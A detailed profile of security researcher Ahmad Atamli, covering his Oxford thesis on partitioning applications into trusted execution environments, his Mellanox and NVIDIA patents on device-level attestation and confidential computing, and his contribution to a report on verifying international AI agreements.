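# Ahmad Atamli: his work on trusted computing, confidential computing and the verification of AI agreements

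## Who Ahmad Atamli is and the ideas his work rests on

Ahmad Atamli is a computer security researcher who specialises in hardware and systems security. He is a lecturer in cyber security at the University of Southampton and an inventor on patents that belong to NVIDIA, the American company whose chips run much of the world's AI. In July 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published a report he co-wrote with 26 others on how states could verify one another's compliance with international agreements on AI. The report lists his affiliation as Southampton, not NVIDIA.

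Throughout his career, Atamli has worked on how to protect a computation, and check it from a distance, on a machine whose owner or system software the user does not trust. A state that wants to know what ran in a rival's data centre has a version of the same problem, since the rival owns the machines and will not want to hand over its models or data. This probably explains his part in the report, but that is an inference from his field, as no published account describes how he came to join it.

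### Career

Atamli received his first degree, in electrical and computer engineering, in 2012 from the Technion, Israel's technical university in Haifa, according to his University of Southampton staff biography, *Dr Ahmad Atamli*. By 2014 he was publishing with Andrew Martin, the Oxford professor who supervised his doctorate. Atamli's thesis, *Partitioning the Trusted Computing Base of Applications on Commodity Systems* (summer term 2017), is about ways of dividing an application into protected parts.

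In the acknowledgements he thanked "my team and the entire Mellanox Technologies family", and named two people there, Peter Paneah and Ofir Arkin. Mellanox was an Israeli maker of networking hardware for data centres. The wording suggests that he worked there during the doctorate. That fits with a second biography, the University of Oxford's *Ahmad Atamli*, in which he designed secure hardware and communication protocols "for many years" before his postdoctoral post. His first degree was from 2012 and he had an Oxford paper in 2014, so he could hardly have spent many years designing hardware unless some of that work overlapped with his studies. The biography doesn't name an employer, but Mellanox is the only company he thanked.

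After his doctorate he worked as a postdoctoral researcher with the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In 2019 he returned to Oxford as a lecturer on its master's course in software engineering, then moved to Southampton to lead research on hardware security. Neither biography includes a date for the move to Southampton.

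The Southampton biography lists ASSURED and TrustedFog as projects funded by Horizon 2020, then the European Union's research programme. It gives no detail on TrustedFog. ASSURED aimed to check networked machines, such as those in safety-critical supply chains, while they run instead of testing every possible state beforehand. The EU's project summary, CORDIS's *An innovative runtime assurance framework for securing CPS supply chains*, includes attestation and trusted execution among the project's methods, both central to Atamli's own research. Martel Innovate's *ASSURED project future proofs critical IT systems against cyberattacks* shows that Mellanox was a partner, so he may have joined the project through the company or through a university.

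More recently he led IOTEE, a Southampton project on extending trusted execution from the processor to the devices around it. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, funded the project, which ran from September 2023 to September 2025 according to the University of Birmingham's *IOTEE*. He has continued to publish from Southampton since then, and the University of Southampton's *Doctor Ahmad Atamli* lists a 2026 journal article, with three co-authors, on the security of chips that speed up deep learning.

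### The link to NVIDIA

Atamli's connection to Mellanox, which NVIDIA bought in 2020, is at least as old as his thesis, so his career was not simply a move from Oxford to NVIDIA.

The clearest evidence of where he worked later comes from two papers from March 2024. *One for All and All for One* (Chilese, Mitev and colleagues, 2024), on detecting attacks on small embedded computers, lists him as a co-author affiliated with both NVIDIA and the University of Southampton. *DL2Fence* (Wang, Halak and colleagues, 2024), on attacks against the networks inside chips, gives Southampton as his only affiliation. The two roles therefore overlapped for at least some time. Neither paper gives his job title at NVIDIA or the dates he worked there, and neither do the university biographies or patent listings. He may have stayed on Mellanox's staff throughout and moved to NVIDIA with the rest of the company,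 left and come back, or held a part-time post.

The patents have to be matched to him by hand, partly because of his name. Patent Leaderboard's *Ahmad Atamlh*, a page on a website that compiles US patent data, lists five patents under a misspelt surname. Under the usual spelling, Patent Leaderboard's *Ahmad Atamli* has two more for 2024, and the site's page for 2025 has another four, which makes at least eleven. Several details tie both spellings to the Oxford graduate:

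- A 2020 patent under "Atamlh" covers trusted "out-of-band" copying of a computer's memory, meaning copying by a route that bypasses the main operating system. Patent Leaderboard's 2020 list for *Ahmad Atamlh* gives Arkin and Paneah as co-inventors, the same two Mellanox colleagues he thanked in the thesis. A paper he wrote with Crowcroft in 2019 has nearly the same title.
- The patent for a "secure flash controller", again under "Atamlh", places the inventor in Oxford, as StorageNewsletter's *Mellanox/Nvidia Assigned Four Patents* (2023) records.
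- Yuval Itkin, a co-inventor on that patent, is also a co-inventor on two of the 2025 patents under "Atamli".
- Meni Orenbach, the other NVIDIA author on the March 2024 paper, shares two patents with him.

This and the double affiliation leave little doubt that the inventor and the academic are the same person. The patents don't reliably show when he worked at each place, because a patent can be granted years after the invention and its ownership may not change promptly when a company is bought. The flash controller patent was still in Mellanox's name in 2023, three years after the purchase.

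His academic papers also appear under several names. He signed the earliest as A. W. Atamli and many of the later Oxford ones as Atamli-Reineh, while the title page of his thesis has Ahmad Atamli. An online index of computer scientists has an entry for *Ahmad Atamli-Reineh* that lists at least 19 papers from 2014 to 2024 under one ORCID number, an identifier that stays with a researcher through changes of name or employer. These include the Oxford papers and the 2024 paper with the NVIDIA affiliation.

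### The ideas, through one example

Suppose a hospital rents a server from a cloud company to run a statistical analysis of its patient records. The hospital can encrypt the records on the disk and as they cross the network, but an ordinary processor needs them decrypted in memory to compute with them. At that point, the operating system can read them, as can the hypervisor (the program that lets several customers share one machine) and an administrator who controls either.

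The **trusted computing base**, or TCB, is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the hospital's records to stay safe. A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would break the system's security, whether or not it deserves confidence. On an ordinary rented server, the TCB is huge. It includes the processor, the firmware that starts the machine, the hypervisor, the operating system with its millions of lines of code, and the hospital's own program. One serious flaw in any of these may expose the records.

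The hospital might start by trying to find out what the server is running. Many computers contain a **Trusted Platform Module**, or TPM, a chip or firmware component that stores keys and records measurements of the software the machine has loaded. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the software changes by a single bit. As the machine starts, each piece of software measures the next one before handing over control, and the TPM folds every measurement into a register by the rule

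new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The final value thus depends on every component loaded and on the order of loading, and a malicious program that starts late cannot erase the trace of what came before it.

**Remote attestation** lets a device send that record to a distant party in a signed report, proving what hardware it is and what software it runs. The hospital sends the server a fresh random number. The TPM signs the number together with its register values, using a key that never leaves the TPM. The hospital checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer, checks that the random number is the one it sent (otherwise the server could replay an old report made before its software was altered), and compares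 the register values with those it expects. Chilese and colleagues use the standard terms, in which the party that checks is the verifier and the machine being checked is the prover. The 2025 report on AI agreements applies the same terms to states.

With attestation alone, the hospital may know exactly which operating system and hypervisor the cloud company runs, but it still depends on all of that code and on the people who administer it. A **trusted execution environment**, or TEE, reduces this dependence. It is an area of a processor or device whose code and data the rest of the system, including the operating system, cannot read or change. In typical designs, the processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that only it holds, and blocks access from outside. The operating system still controls when the protected program runs, so the cloud company can halt the hospital's analysis at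 any time. But if the hardware works as designed, the company cannot look at the records or secretly alter the result.

An **enclave** is a TEE that holds part or all of one application. The best-known kind comes from **Intel SGX** (Software Guard Extensions), a feature of some Intel processors. With SGX, the hospital would put the code that decrypts and analyses records inside the enclave and leave the rest of the program, such as its menus and network connections, outside. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a set of NVIDIA slides, developers must either rewrite the application to decide what to protect or add a layer of software that handles the protected memory for them, and code in the enclave cannot call the operating system directly. A **confidential virtual machine** instead shields a whole virtual machine from the cloud operator's software. The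 hospital's program then runs unchanged, but the TCB again includes the operating system inside that virtual machine.

**Confidential computing** protects data during processing by running the computation inside an attested, hardware-based TEE. Before sending anything sensitive, the hospital asks the TEE for a signed report and checks that the hardware is genuine and the code is what it expects. It releases the key that decrypts the records only if both checks pass. The TEE then analyses the records and returns an encrypted result. The Alan Turing Institute leads TRUSTEE, a British project that is testing this arrangement for research on sensitive data. Its partners include UK Biobank, a large store of health data. According to DARE UK's *Next-Gen Catalysts*, the project's aim is secure analysis on outside systems without having to trust their administrators.

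Merritt's NVIDIA explainer, *What Is Confidential Computing?*, describes the method as a way of proving that no one viewed or altered the work. That slightly overstates what it can prove. The signed report identifies the hardware and the code, but to conclude that nobody looked, the hospital must also assume that the chip has no exploitable flaw and that its maker has kept the signing keys safe. The hospital now has to trust the chip company instead of the cloud company. Most hospitals are better off with that arrangement, but two rival governments would find it much harder to accept if the chip company were based in one of their countries. The 2025 report uses the term "verifiable confidential computing" for a version in which both sides could check the hardware and the code.

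The processor is also no longer the only part of a server that handles the data. A **data processing unit**, or DPU, is a programmable network device that takes over networking, storage and security work from a server's main processor. NVIDIA's DPUs grew out of Mellanox technology, according to Techtime's *NVIDIA Unveils BlueField-4 and Hardware Cyber Defense* (2025). If the hospital's records pass through a DPU unencrypted, the DPU and its software become part of the TCB. The same is true of a graphics processor that does the calculations. Atamli's patents and his later university research deal largely with such devices.

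Even when all the hardware works correctly, the hospital's own program may have a bug that lets an attacker act from inside the protected area. Ordinary attestation will not reveal this, because it measures the code the machine loaded, and the attacker need not change that code. In return-oriented programming, for instance, an attacker strings together fragments of the program's existing code to do something its programmers never intended. Subtler, data-oriented attacks alter values in memory so that the program follows paths its code allows but that are wrong in the circumstances.

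In the paper that documents Atamli's two affiliations, Chilese and colleagues offer one response, a system called RAGE that attests to a program's behaviour as it runs. A tracer protected by a TEE records which blocks of code the program passes through. The verifier turns the record into a graph, and a neural network trained on a single known-good run measures how far the new run departs from that one. Further good runs set the threshold for an alarm. RAGE detected 40 real-world attacks on embedded software. On artificial attacks against OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were justified, was 97.49% for return-oriented attacks and 84.42% for data-oriented ones. It also raised a false alarm on 5.47% of harmless runs, or about one in eighteen, which would mean frequent false alarms on a machine that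 attests all day.

Another response is to put less code inside the protected area and to divide it so that a bug in one part of the program does not expose the secrets held in another. This approach was the subject of Atamli's doctorate.

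## Oxford research: dividing applications into protected parts

When Atamli finished his thesis in 2017, programmers already had hardware that could shield part of a program from the rest of the machine. Most smartphones contained ARM's TrustZone, which splits a processor into a "normal world" and a "secure world", and Intel had released SGX in 2015. But programmers lacked a method for deciding which parts of a program to protect. Atamli reviewed ten earlier systems for splitting programs, published between 2003 and 2016, and found that each one worked for particular programs and defended against a particular kind of attacker. Nearly all of them also relied on the operating system to keep the parts separate, which doesn't work if the attacker controls the operating system.

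Most programs run as a single process in which any piece of code can read all the data. A bug in a minor imported library can therefore expose a web server's passwords and encryption keys. Moving the whole program into a TEE protects it from the operating system but not from its own bugs. Dividing it into several TEEs limits the damage from a bug, but each crossing between them slows the program down. Atamli treated partitioning as a trade-off between protection from the operating system, containment of the program's own bugs and normal speed, and wrote that nobody had yet fully achieved all three.

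He hypothesised that TEEs can reduce the harm from software flaws in large applications while preserving the applications' main functions and acceptable performance. He also hypothesised that patterns of partitioning can counter vulnerabilities and limit attacks. Both hypotheses concern what is possible, not how often partitioning will help, so a few working examples are strong evidence for them.

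Atamli assumed an attacker who can run any software on the machine, read all its memory and replace the operating system, but who cannot break the TEE itself. He did not guarantee that the protected program would keep running.

### Four ways to divide a program

*Securing Application with Software Partitioning* (Atamli-Reineh and Martin, 2015), which Atamli wrote with his supervisor, described four schemes for partitioning applications and applied them to OpenSSL. He developed the schemes further with two more co-authors in a journal article, *A framework for application partitioning using trusted execution environments* (Atamli-Reineh, Paverd and colleagues, 2017), which became the core of his thesis.

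The whole-application scheme puts the entire program in one TEE, except for the parts that deal with the operating system, such as those that open files or network connections. The single-TEE scheme puts only the sensitive data and the code that handles it directly in one TEE. With individual TEEs, each secret shares a TEE only with the code that uses it, so a server with a separate key for each user needs a TEE for each key. The hybrid scheme groups secrets when separating them would add no protection. For example, if one key encrypts some data and a second key encrypts the first, a thief with either key could get the data, so the two keys can share a TEE.

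Atamli ranked the schemes on several measures:

- Code inside each TEE: whole application ≥ single TEE ≥ hybrid ≥ individual TEEs
- Number of TEEs: individual TEEs ≥ hybrid ≥ single TEE = whole application = 1
- Number of times the program enters a TEE: individual TEEs ≥ hybrid ≥ either of the one-TEE schemes

Less code reduces the chance of a bug, but each additional entry into a TEE adds switching time. The hybrid and individual schemes may also need copies of the same code in several TEEs, so that one user's data never passes through another user's TEE. These rankings are based on the schemes' definitions, not on measurements.

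Atamli wrote that every possible partition fits exactly one of the four types, but his own examples fit less neatly. The 2015 version of the single-TEE scheme had two enclaves. In his thesis, he defined the scheme by its single TEE but again counted two enclaves in the OpenSSL comparison.

### Heartbleed under each scheme

The main test case was Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL. A client can check that a connection is still alive by sending the server a short "heartbeat" message and asking for it back. The client also states the message's length, which the faulty code did not check. A client that sent a few bytes but claimed to have sent thousands would receive its own message followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the private key that proves the server's identity.

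Suppose first that all of OpenSSL is in one enclave. The heartbeat code then shares memory with the private key and the session keys, which encrypt individual connections. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory against outsiders, but the heartbeat code is inside, so it reads the keys unencrypted and sends them to the attacker, just as it would without the enclave.

The single-TEE scheme puts the keys and the code that negotiates connections inside one enclave and leaves the heartbeat code outside. According to Atamli-Reineh and Martin, if the over-read reaches the enclave's memory, it returns only encrypted data. The keys are safe, but usernames and passwords in the server's ordinary memory still leak. All users' session keys also share the same enclave, so a bug in the code there could expose every connection.

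With individual TEEs, one enclave holds only the private key. Each connection adds two more, one for the negotiation and session key and one for exchanging data, so ten connections need 21 enclaves. Each connection also needs three secure channels between enclaves. The hybrid scheme uses one enclave per connection plus a shared one, so ten connections need 11 enclaves, with two channels per connection. Both designs keep the keys away from the heartbeat code and separate each user's session key from the others.

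Keeping the faulty code and the secret in different places therefore stops the leak. In the whole-application design for Apache, the widely used web server, Atamli left OpenSSL outside the enclave, so even the coarsest scheme would protect Apache's passwords from Heartbleed. But developers rarely know in advance which code is faulty. Atamli proposed keeping each protected part small enough to prove correct mathematically, but he left such proofs to future work.

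Atamli ran the Heartbleed attack on a small test server with a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, and a search tool found a key in the data the server returned. After he moved the sensitive code into an enclave, the tool found no key. This is good evidence that the basic idea works, but the prototype handled only one connection, because he could not start more copies of the enclave without defining them in advance. The experiment therefore did not test the separation between users, which is the main reason to prefer the hybrid scheme to a single TEE.

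An attacker can also impersonate the server without stealing its key, by taking over code outside the enclave that can get the enclave to sign any message. The Heartbleed test did not cover this danger, but Atamli discussed it at length and proposed that enclaves attest to one another before accepting sensitive requests.

### The Apache, OpenSSL and SQLite results

To see whether the schemes would help against flaws other than Heartbleed, Atamli judged which published flaws in OpenSSL and Apache each scheme would stop.

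| Scheme | Code in each TEE | Duplicated code | Enclaves for ten OpenSSL connections | OpenSSL flaws stopped (of 4) | Apache flaws stopped (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole application | Largest | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single TEE | Smaller | No | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Individual TEEs | Smallest | Possibly | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| Hybrid | Between single and individual | Possibly | 11 | 4 | 6 |

Except for Heartbleed, one of the four OpenSSL flaws, these scores come from analysis, not from attacks on working systems. The Apache column is the weaker of the two. Atamli wrote in the text that the single-TEE scheme stops two of the six flaws, but his table lists four. At least one of the six is not in the web server. NIST's *CVE-2015-1836 Detail* places it in Apache HBase, a separate database product, and attributes it to incorrect access rules, which moving code into an enclave would not obviously fix.

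He also built a version of Apache with OpenSSL in one enclave and the login library in another. He reported latency of 20% to 60%, presumably meaning the increase over the ordinary server. He classed this version as the single-TEE scheme, although it uses two enclaves.

The fullest performance measurements are for SQLite, a widely used database engine. Atamli used the hybrid scheme with SQLite to hide users' data from the company that runs the server. Each client connects to its own session enclave, which passes encrypted commands to a shared enclave that holds the master key. The shared enclave interprets each command and encrypts each field separately before the database writes it to disk, so a search by ID number needs to decrypt only the ID fields. The shared enclave also stores a hash of each row's original contents to reveal whether someone has swapped encrypted fields between rows.

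| Operation | Ordinary SQLite (ns) | Protected version (ns) | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSERT | 992 | 1,120 | 12.23% |
| SELECT | 120 | 174 | 45.56% |
| DELETE | 800 | 1,040 | 30.34% |
| UPDATE | 203 | 374 | 84.23% |

For small insertions of 95 bytes, throughput fell from about 79,000 to 72,000 requests per second, or 9%. The relative figures are probably more reliable than the absolute ones. At 79,000 requests per second, each insertion takes nearly 13 microseconds, more than ten times the 992 nanoseconds in the table, and the thesis does not explain the difference.

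Protection also increases the size of the example row in the thesis from 68 bytes to 248, including the hash. The hash is exactly 32 bytes, the size of a bare SHA-256 value, so it appears to be unencrypted. This looks like a weakness, because anyone who could guess a row's contents could confirm the guess by hashing it.

By Atamli's count, each session enclave held about 2,500 lines of code, excluding the part that secures the network connection, and the shared enclave held close to 4,000. He found no suitable published flaws in SQLite, so this case study tests speed but not resistance to bugs. He concluded that careful partitioning affects performance "only marginally", which is fair for insertions but generous for updates, which took almost twice as long. Enclaves at the time were limited to 128 MB of memory, so a large table would have had to be processed in pieces.

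### Phones and connected devices

Atamli's other Oxford work was mostly about phones and household devices. In 2016 he and four co-authors analysed KNOX, which separates work applications from personal ones on Samsung phones. Atamli reported that all the applications inside KNOX shared an unencrypted clipboard, which other researchers had found a way to read from outside. KNOX also relied on a "warranty bit", a marker that shows whether someone has tampered with the phone, but attackers had got round the check by replacing the function that performed it.

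He argued that giving each KNOX container its own TEE would limit both problems, and used SGX to explain how. He did not build this design, and it would have been hard to apply to the phones of the time because they used TrustZone, which he said suits only the schemes with a single TEE.

He did build a login system for mobile banking that needed only one, using Microsoft's software TPM, which ran in TrustZone's secure world. When the customer registers, the TPM locks the bank credentials to the measured software, an activation key from the bank and the customer's PIN. At each login, the phone feeds all three into the TPM's registers, and the TPM releases the credentials only if the result matches. It also signs the register values so that the bank can check the phone's state.

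Atamli timed five basic TPM operations on a Nokia Lumia 830, running each 10,000 times, and their averages ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 milliseconds. He then used a flaw in the Windows kernel to gain privileged access and tried to guess the PIN. The TPM locked him out for five minutes after ten wrong attempts, although he could still stop the service from working. A malicious application could have avoided the lockout by recording the PIN as the customer typed it, and the design assumes that this does not happen. Atamli also acknowledged that a software TPM is less secure than a separate chip, because it shares the secure world with other code that may have bugs.

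The earliest paper on his publication list is *Threat-Based Security Analysis for the Internet of Things*, which he wrote with Martin in 2014. It does not have its own chapter in the thesis. He returned to connected devices in a 2016 paper on smart homes, where his part was to define the use cases and the security risks of each.

Atamli also described his share of two papers led by Giuseppe Petracca. AuDroid (2015) deals with attacks through phones' audio channels. Atamli helped define the trust model and some of the attack scenarios, and worked on the related parts of the implementation. AWARE (2017) deals with the abuse of sensors such as cameras and microphones. Atamli analysed application binaries for some of the tables and wrote the text on attack scenarios and related work.

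### Automatic partitioning and side channels

Atamli divided his programs by hand, which takes detailed knowledge of the code and leaves room for mistakes. In the same year, *Glamdring* (Lind, Priebe and colleagues, 2017) presented a tool that does much of this work automatically for C programs. The developer marks the points where sensitive data enters or leaves. The tool follows the data forward to find every function that might read it, and works backward from the outputs to find every function that might alter them. It moves these functions into one enclave and adds checks at the boundary. Without them, an attacker might, for example, switch on a debugging option outside the enclave and make the code inside reveal its secrets.

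The main advantage over manual partitioning is that developers have reason to believe nothing sensitive remains outside the enclave, provided they marked the right data and the analysis is sound. The drawback is a larger protected part, because the tool includes any function that might touch the data. For LibreSSL, a library derived from OpenSSL, the tool put 38,291 lines of code in the enclave, or 22% of the total. Atamli isolated OpenSSL's connection code in a few thousand lines. These figures are not directly comparable, because Lind and colleagues were protecting a key that signs certificates rather than a web server's connections.

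Atamli objected that a tool with only one enclave cannot limit the damage from a bug inside that enclave. The general point is right, but his example was poor. He wrote that the protected part of LibreSSL included the library that handles secure connections, and that a flaw like Heartbleed would therefore go unchecked. But Lind and colleagues left the secure-communication modules outside the enclave and put only 13% of that library's functions inside, so a heartbeat bug would probably have been outside, where it would be harmless.

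Their measurements do support his concern about the number of entries. Partitioned LibreSSL signed 36 certificates per second on each processor core, down from 63, and entered the enclave 6,617 times for each signature. Partitioned Memcached, a program that stores data in memory for quick access, handled 160,000 requests per second, compared with at least 530,000 without protection. SCONE, which runs the whole program inside an enclave, handled at least 270,000 because it avoids these entries, but it did so without network encryption and had about three times as much code inside the enclave. Moving at most four more functions into the enclave made Lind and colleagues' partitioned programs 1.6 to 4 times as fast.

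Their figures also suggest a drawback of having many enclaves. Of the 42,800 lines in the Memcached enclave, 24,688 came from Intel's development kit. Atamli pointed out that every enclave would repeat this overhead, but his line counts for SQLite seem to leave it out. Twenty-one small enclaves may therefore contain much more code than the sensitive parts alone.

Researchers did not settle on partitioning. *Graphene-SGX* instead ran unmodified applications in enclaves, contrary to what it described as a widespread belief that SGX required major changes to code. Two years after the thesis, Melara, Freedman and Bowman (2019), in *EnclaveDom*, were still working on how to separate privileges in large applications that use TEEs.

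Neither Atamli nor Lind and colleagues tried to stop side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from a program's behaviour without reading its protected memory. For instance, the operating system still manages an enclave's memory, so it can make pages unavailable and see which ones the program tries to access. If the pattern of access depends on a key, it can reveal part of that key. Timing can also reveal secrets in a similar way. Atamli listed side channels among his attacker's capabilities but later excluded them from the scope of his thesis.

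This is a serious gap in a design meant to withstand a hostile operating system, and dividing a program more finely could make it worse. Atamli noted that even when the whole application runs in one enclave, the operating system can learn a lot from the pattern of access. With an enclave for each user or key, it can also see whose enclave is active, when and how often, even if it can't read anything inside.

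## From processors to attached devices: the Turing Institute and NVIDIA work

The enclaves in Atamli's thesis protect data only while it stays in the main processor and the memory that the processor encrypts. Large computations rarely stay there. An AI model runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and its data reaches them through network cards and storage drives with their own processors, memory and firmware. Any device that handles the data unencrypted becomes part of the TCB. *Attestation in the age of AI*, an article from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, argues that protection therefore has to cover the whole path to the accelerator.

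After his doctorate, Atamli first used a device to inspect a server that might be compromised. He later worked on devices that could become part of a server's protected area.

### Reading a server's memory from a network card

Malware scanners usually run on the same processor as the malware. Malware that controls the operating system can feed the scanner false data, or act harmlessly while the scanner is running. In *IO-Trust* (2019), Atamli, Giuseppe Petracca and Jon Crowcroft proposed reading the server's memory from a separate device plugged into the server.

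Many devices can read a server's main memory directly, without involving the processor. Servers often restrict this with an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that sits between the devices and the memory. When a device requests a "bus address", the IOMMU looks up the physical location in a table. The operating system or hypervisor writes that table, so malware that controls either one can change it to make the device read a harmless region instead of the one it was meant to read.

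Atamli's way round this uses a feature of PCIe, the standard connection between a server and its devices. A device may ask for a translation in advance and then send requests that contain the physical address itself, with a two-bit field marking the address as already translated. Atamlh, Arkin and Paneah (2019), in *Trusted out-of-band memory acquisition for IOMMU-based computer systems*, a patent application, described a device that skips the translation:

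1. The device chooses a physical address to read.
2. It puts the address in a read request and marks it "translated", although it never asked for a translation.
3. The IOMMU fetches the data without consulting the table.
4. If something blocks the request, the device treats this as a sign of tampering.

Rewriting the table therefore no longer hides anything. The device can read the memory of ordinary programs and of the operating system's kernel.

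Mellanox applied for this patent in April 2018, sixteen months before the paper came out, so the method was not purely a product of Atamli's time at the Turing Institute. The US patent office granted it in 2020, and the European Patent Office granted the European version, *Trusted Out-of-Band Memory Acquisition for IOMMU-Based Computer Systems*, in 2022. In May 2019 Atamli presented the approach at a Munich conference as Mellanox's "Chief Researcher and Architect of Security", according to the programme, KuppingerCole's *Secure Identity Best Practice* (2019). He proposed running it on SmartNICs, network cards with their own processors. Software on the server would not be able to detect when the card was reading the server's memory, and the card could block the network if it found signs of an attack.

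The method gets trustworthy data out of the server, but that is only part of finding malware. A blocked request may be caused by malware or by a wrong setting, which Atamli and colleagues also counted among the things the device would detect. They left the analysis of the data outside the application. That analysis is arguably the harder part, because a scanner has to work out from raw memory what was running, and malware may have altered the records it needs.

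A malicious card could send the same requests and read every customer's data. Atamli, Petracca and Crowcroft argued that on some platforms this access is a useful security tool rather than a vulnerability. Their argument is reasonable if the operator has good grounds to trust the card, but using the card this way puts it and its firmware in the TCB, with access to almost everything in memory.

### A second TEE on the device

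Confidential virtual machines are designed on the opposite assumption, that devices are untrusted, so a card like the one in *IO-Trust* should get nothing useful from their protected memory. According to an Intel white paper, devices could neither read nor write that memory in the first generation, and the workarounds made fast devices considerably slower. A common workaround is the "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the device can reach. The virtual machine puts encrypted data there and the device reads it. To compute with the data, the device still needs a key and a safe place to decrypt it.

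Atamli is the first-named inventor on US patent application 2023/0273808, which gives the device its own TEE. *Confidential Computing Using Parallel Processors with Code and Data Protection*, a Prosecution Insights web page, reproduces a patent examiner's decision on a different NVIDIA application. The examiner quoted Atamli's application at length, so the page contains much of its technical content.

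The Atamli application is very probably number 18/104,086, which Prosecution Insights lists as *Confidential Offloading of Persistent Storage Operations in Confidential Computing Environments*, owned by Mellanox and filed in January 2023. Both texts describe a "primary" TEE on the host, an "auxiliary" TEE on an attached device, a trusted link between them and data that ends up on a storage drive. No document states outright that the two numbers belong to the same application.

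Suppose the hospital from the earlier example wants to save its results to a drive. The main processor could compress and encrypt them, but this would take time away from the analysis. Atamli and his co-inventors would give the job to a DPU:

1. The main processor sets up a TEE in the server's memory, and the DPU sets up another in its own.
2. The DPU produces attestation data about its hardware, configuration and code. A program checks this data before trusting the device, for instance by computing an authentication code and comparing it with the one it received.
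3. The two TEEs open a trusted link. The TCB, which so far included only the main processor and its memory, grows to take in the link and the DPU's TEE.
4. The data moves across. In one version it has one key in the server's memory, another on the link and a third in the DPU's memory, and the hardware decrypts and re-encrypts it at each change.
5. The DPU processes the data, encrypts the result and stores it on a drive outside the protected area.

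When the hospital wants the results back, the DPU reads them from the drive, decrypts and verifies them, and returns them over the trusted link.

The claims, which define what a patent would cover, include options for the DPU to compress the data before encrypting it, and to hash each piece and use the hashes to update a "hierarchical digest". Such a digest is usually a tree in which each level of hashes feeds into the one above, so a device that keeps the top hash safe can detect a change anywhere in the stored data. This goes further than Atamli's SQLite design, which stored a separate hash for each row.

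In another option, the processor that communicates with the drive sits outside the DPU's TEE. A processor inside the TEE encrypts the data first, and the outside processor only forwards it. This keeps one more component out of the TCB, much as Atamli's partitioning schemes kept unneeded code out of an enclave.

The DPU needs access to unencrypted data to compress it, because well-encrypted data looks random and hardly compresses. A flaw in the DPU's approved firmware could therefore expose records that an ordinary network card would have handled only in encrypted form, and attestation would not reveal the flaw. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much work the DPU takes off the main processor.

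In May 2026 application 18/104,086 was still pending, and the examiner had rejected all its current claims. One earlier application described encrypted channels between TEEs on different computers, and another described TEEs on individual accelerators. The examiner considered combining them obvious, and also found the claims unclear about whether the attached device is part of the host. Mellanox had filed an appeal brief in February, and the examiner then reopened the case on new grounds. The company can respond or appeal again.

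The NVIDIA application in which the examiner quoted Atamli's text, *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023), is about GPUs. It describes a virtual machine inside a processor's TEE that exchanges encrypted data with a "parallel processing unit", so that the hypervisor cannot read the data. The examiner found most of the method in an older application by Lal and colleagues, and cited Atamli's application for the missing part, a TEE on the device. Atamli's text covers GPUs as well as DPUs and storage controllers, so it is relevant beyond storage. But the citation doesn't show that NVIDIA's GPU designers got the idea from him, since the two applications came from the same corporate group less than seven weeks apart.

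### The granted patents

The US patent office has granted Atamli and his colleagues six other patents on attached devices and shared data centres since the start of 2024, according to Patent Leaderboard's listings for 2024 and 2025.

| US patent | Title | Granted | Co-inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,863,390 | Path attestation for computing resources | January 2024 | Miriam Menes, Eitan Zahavi, Gil Bloch, Meni Orenbach, Mark Hummel and one other |
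| 12,032,680 | Preserving confidentiality of tenants in cloud environment when deploying security services | July 2024 | Rami Ailabouni, Ahmad N. Saleh, Ariel Levanon, Thanh Nguyen, Mark A. Overby |
| 12,223,051 | Secure in-service firmware update | February 2025 | Mor Hoyda Sfadia, Yuval Itkin, Ariel Shahar, Yaniv Strassberg, Itsik Levi |
| 12,259,963 | Confidential computing with device memory isolation | March 2025 | Boris Pismenny, Miriam Menes, Ilan Pardo, Ariel Shahar, Uria Basher |
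| 12,373,293 | Efficient device recovery | July 2025 | Yuval Itkin, Nadir Muhammad Khan, Edward L. Riegelsberger, Varun Sampath |
| 12,417,278 | Maintaining data confidentiality in shared computing environments | September 2025 | Ilan Pardo, Miriam Menes, Shahaf Shuler, Meni Orenbach, Uria Basher and one other |

Judging by their titles, these works address problems that arise when confidential computing extends beyond one processor. Isolating device memory matters because a DPU or GPU may hold several customers' data at once, and the software that allocates its memory may belong to an operator they don't trust. The patent on shared environments also aims to keep data confidential on machines that several parties use. Path attestation matters because data travelling between two attested machines may pass through switches and network cards that nobody has checked.

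The patent on security services concerns a conflict that *IO-Trust* also raises. A cloud company has good reason to scan its servers for malware, but the customers who share those servers can reasonably object to it reading their memory.

The firmware patent concerns updating a device securely while it remains in service. Such updates affect attestation because new firmware changes the measurements a verifier should expect. The recovery patent concerns restoring a device after a failure.

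His remaining granted patents, which Patent Leaderboard lists under the misspelt surname, are more varied. Besides the memory-reading method and the flash controller, they include a 2020 patent with Itkin on checking the integrity of computer code. Two more, with Elad Mentovich, Ioannis Patronas and Paraskevas Bakopoulos, cover networks within a data centre that use quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys in which eavesdropping leaves detectable traces.

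Atamli did all of this work with others. Itkin is a named inventor on four of the eleven granted patents, and Menes on three. American law requires each named inventor to have contributed to the idea behind at least one claim, but the contributions need not be equal, so the lists of inventors don't show which parts were Atamli's. A patent also doesn't show that NVIDIA used the idea in a product.

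### What NVIDIA offers in 2026

NVIDIA supports confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of GPU. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises that customers can move any model into a protected area without changing its code. Atamli's partitioning schemes required much more work from programmers.

The difference comes largely from the move to confidential virtual machines. A GPU needs a driver, which is normally part of the operating system and so fits badly in an enclave. A confidential virtual machine holds the driver, the operating system and the AI software together. As in Atamli's whole-application scheme, however, a bug in the AI software may expose anything else inside.

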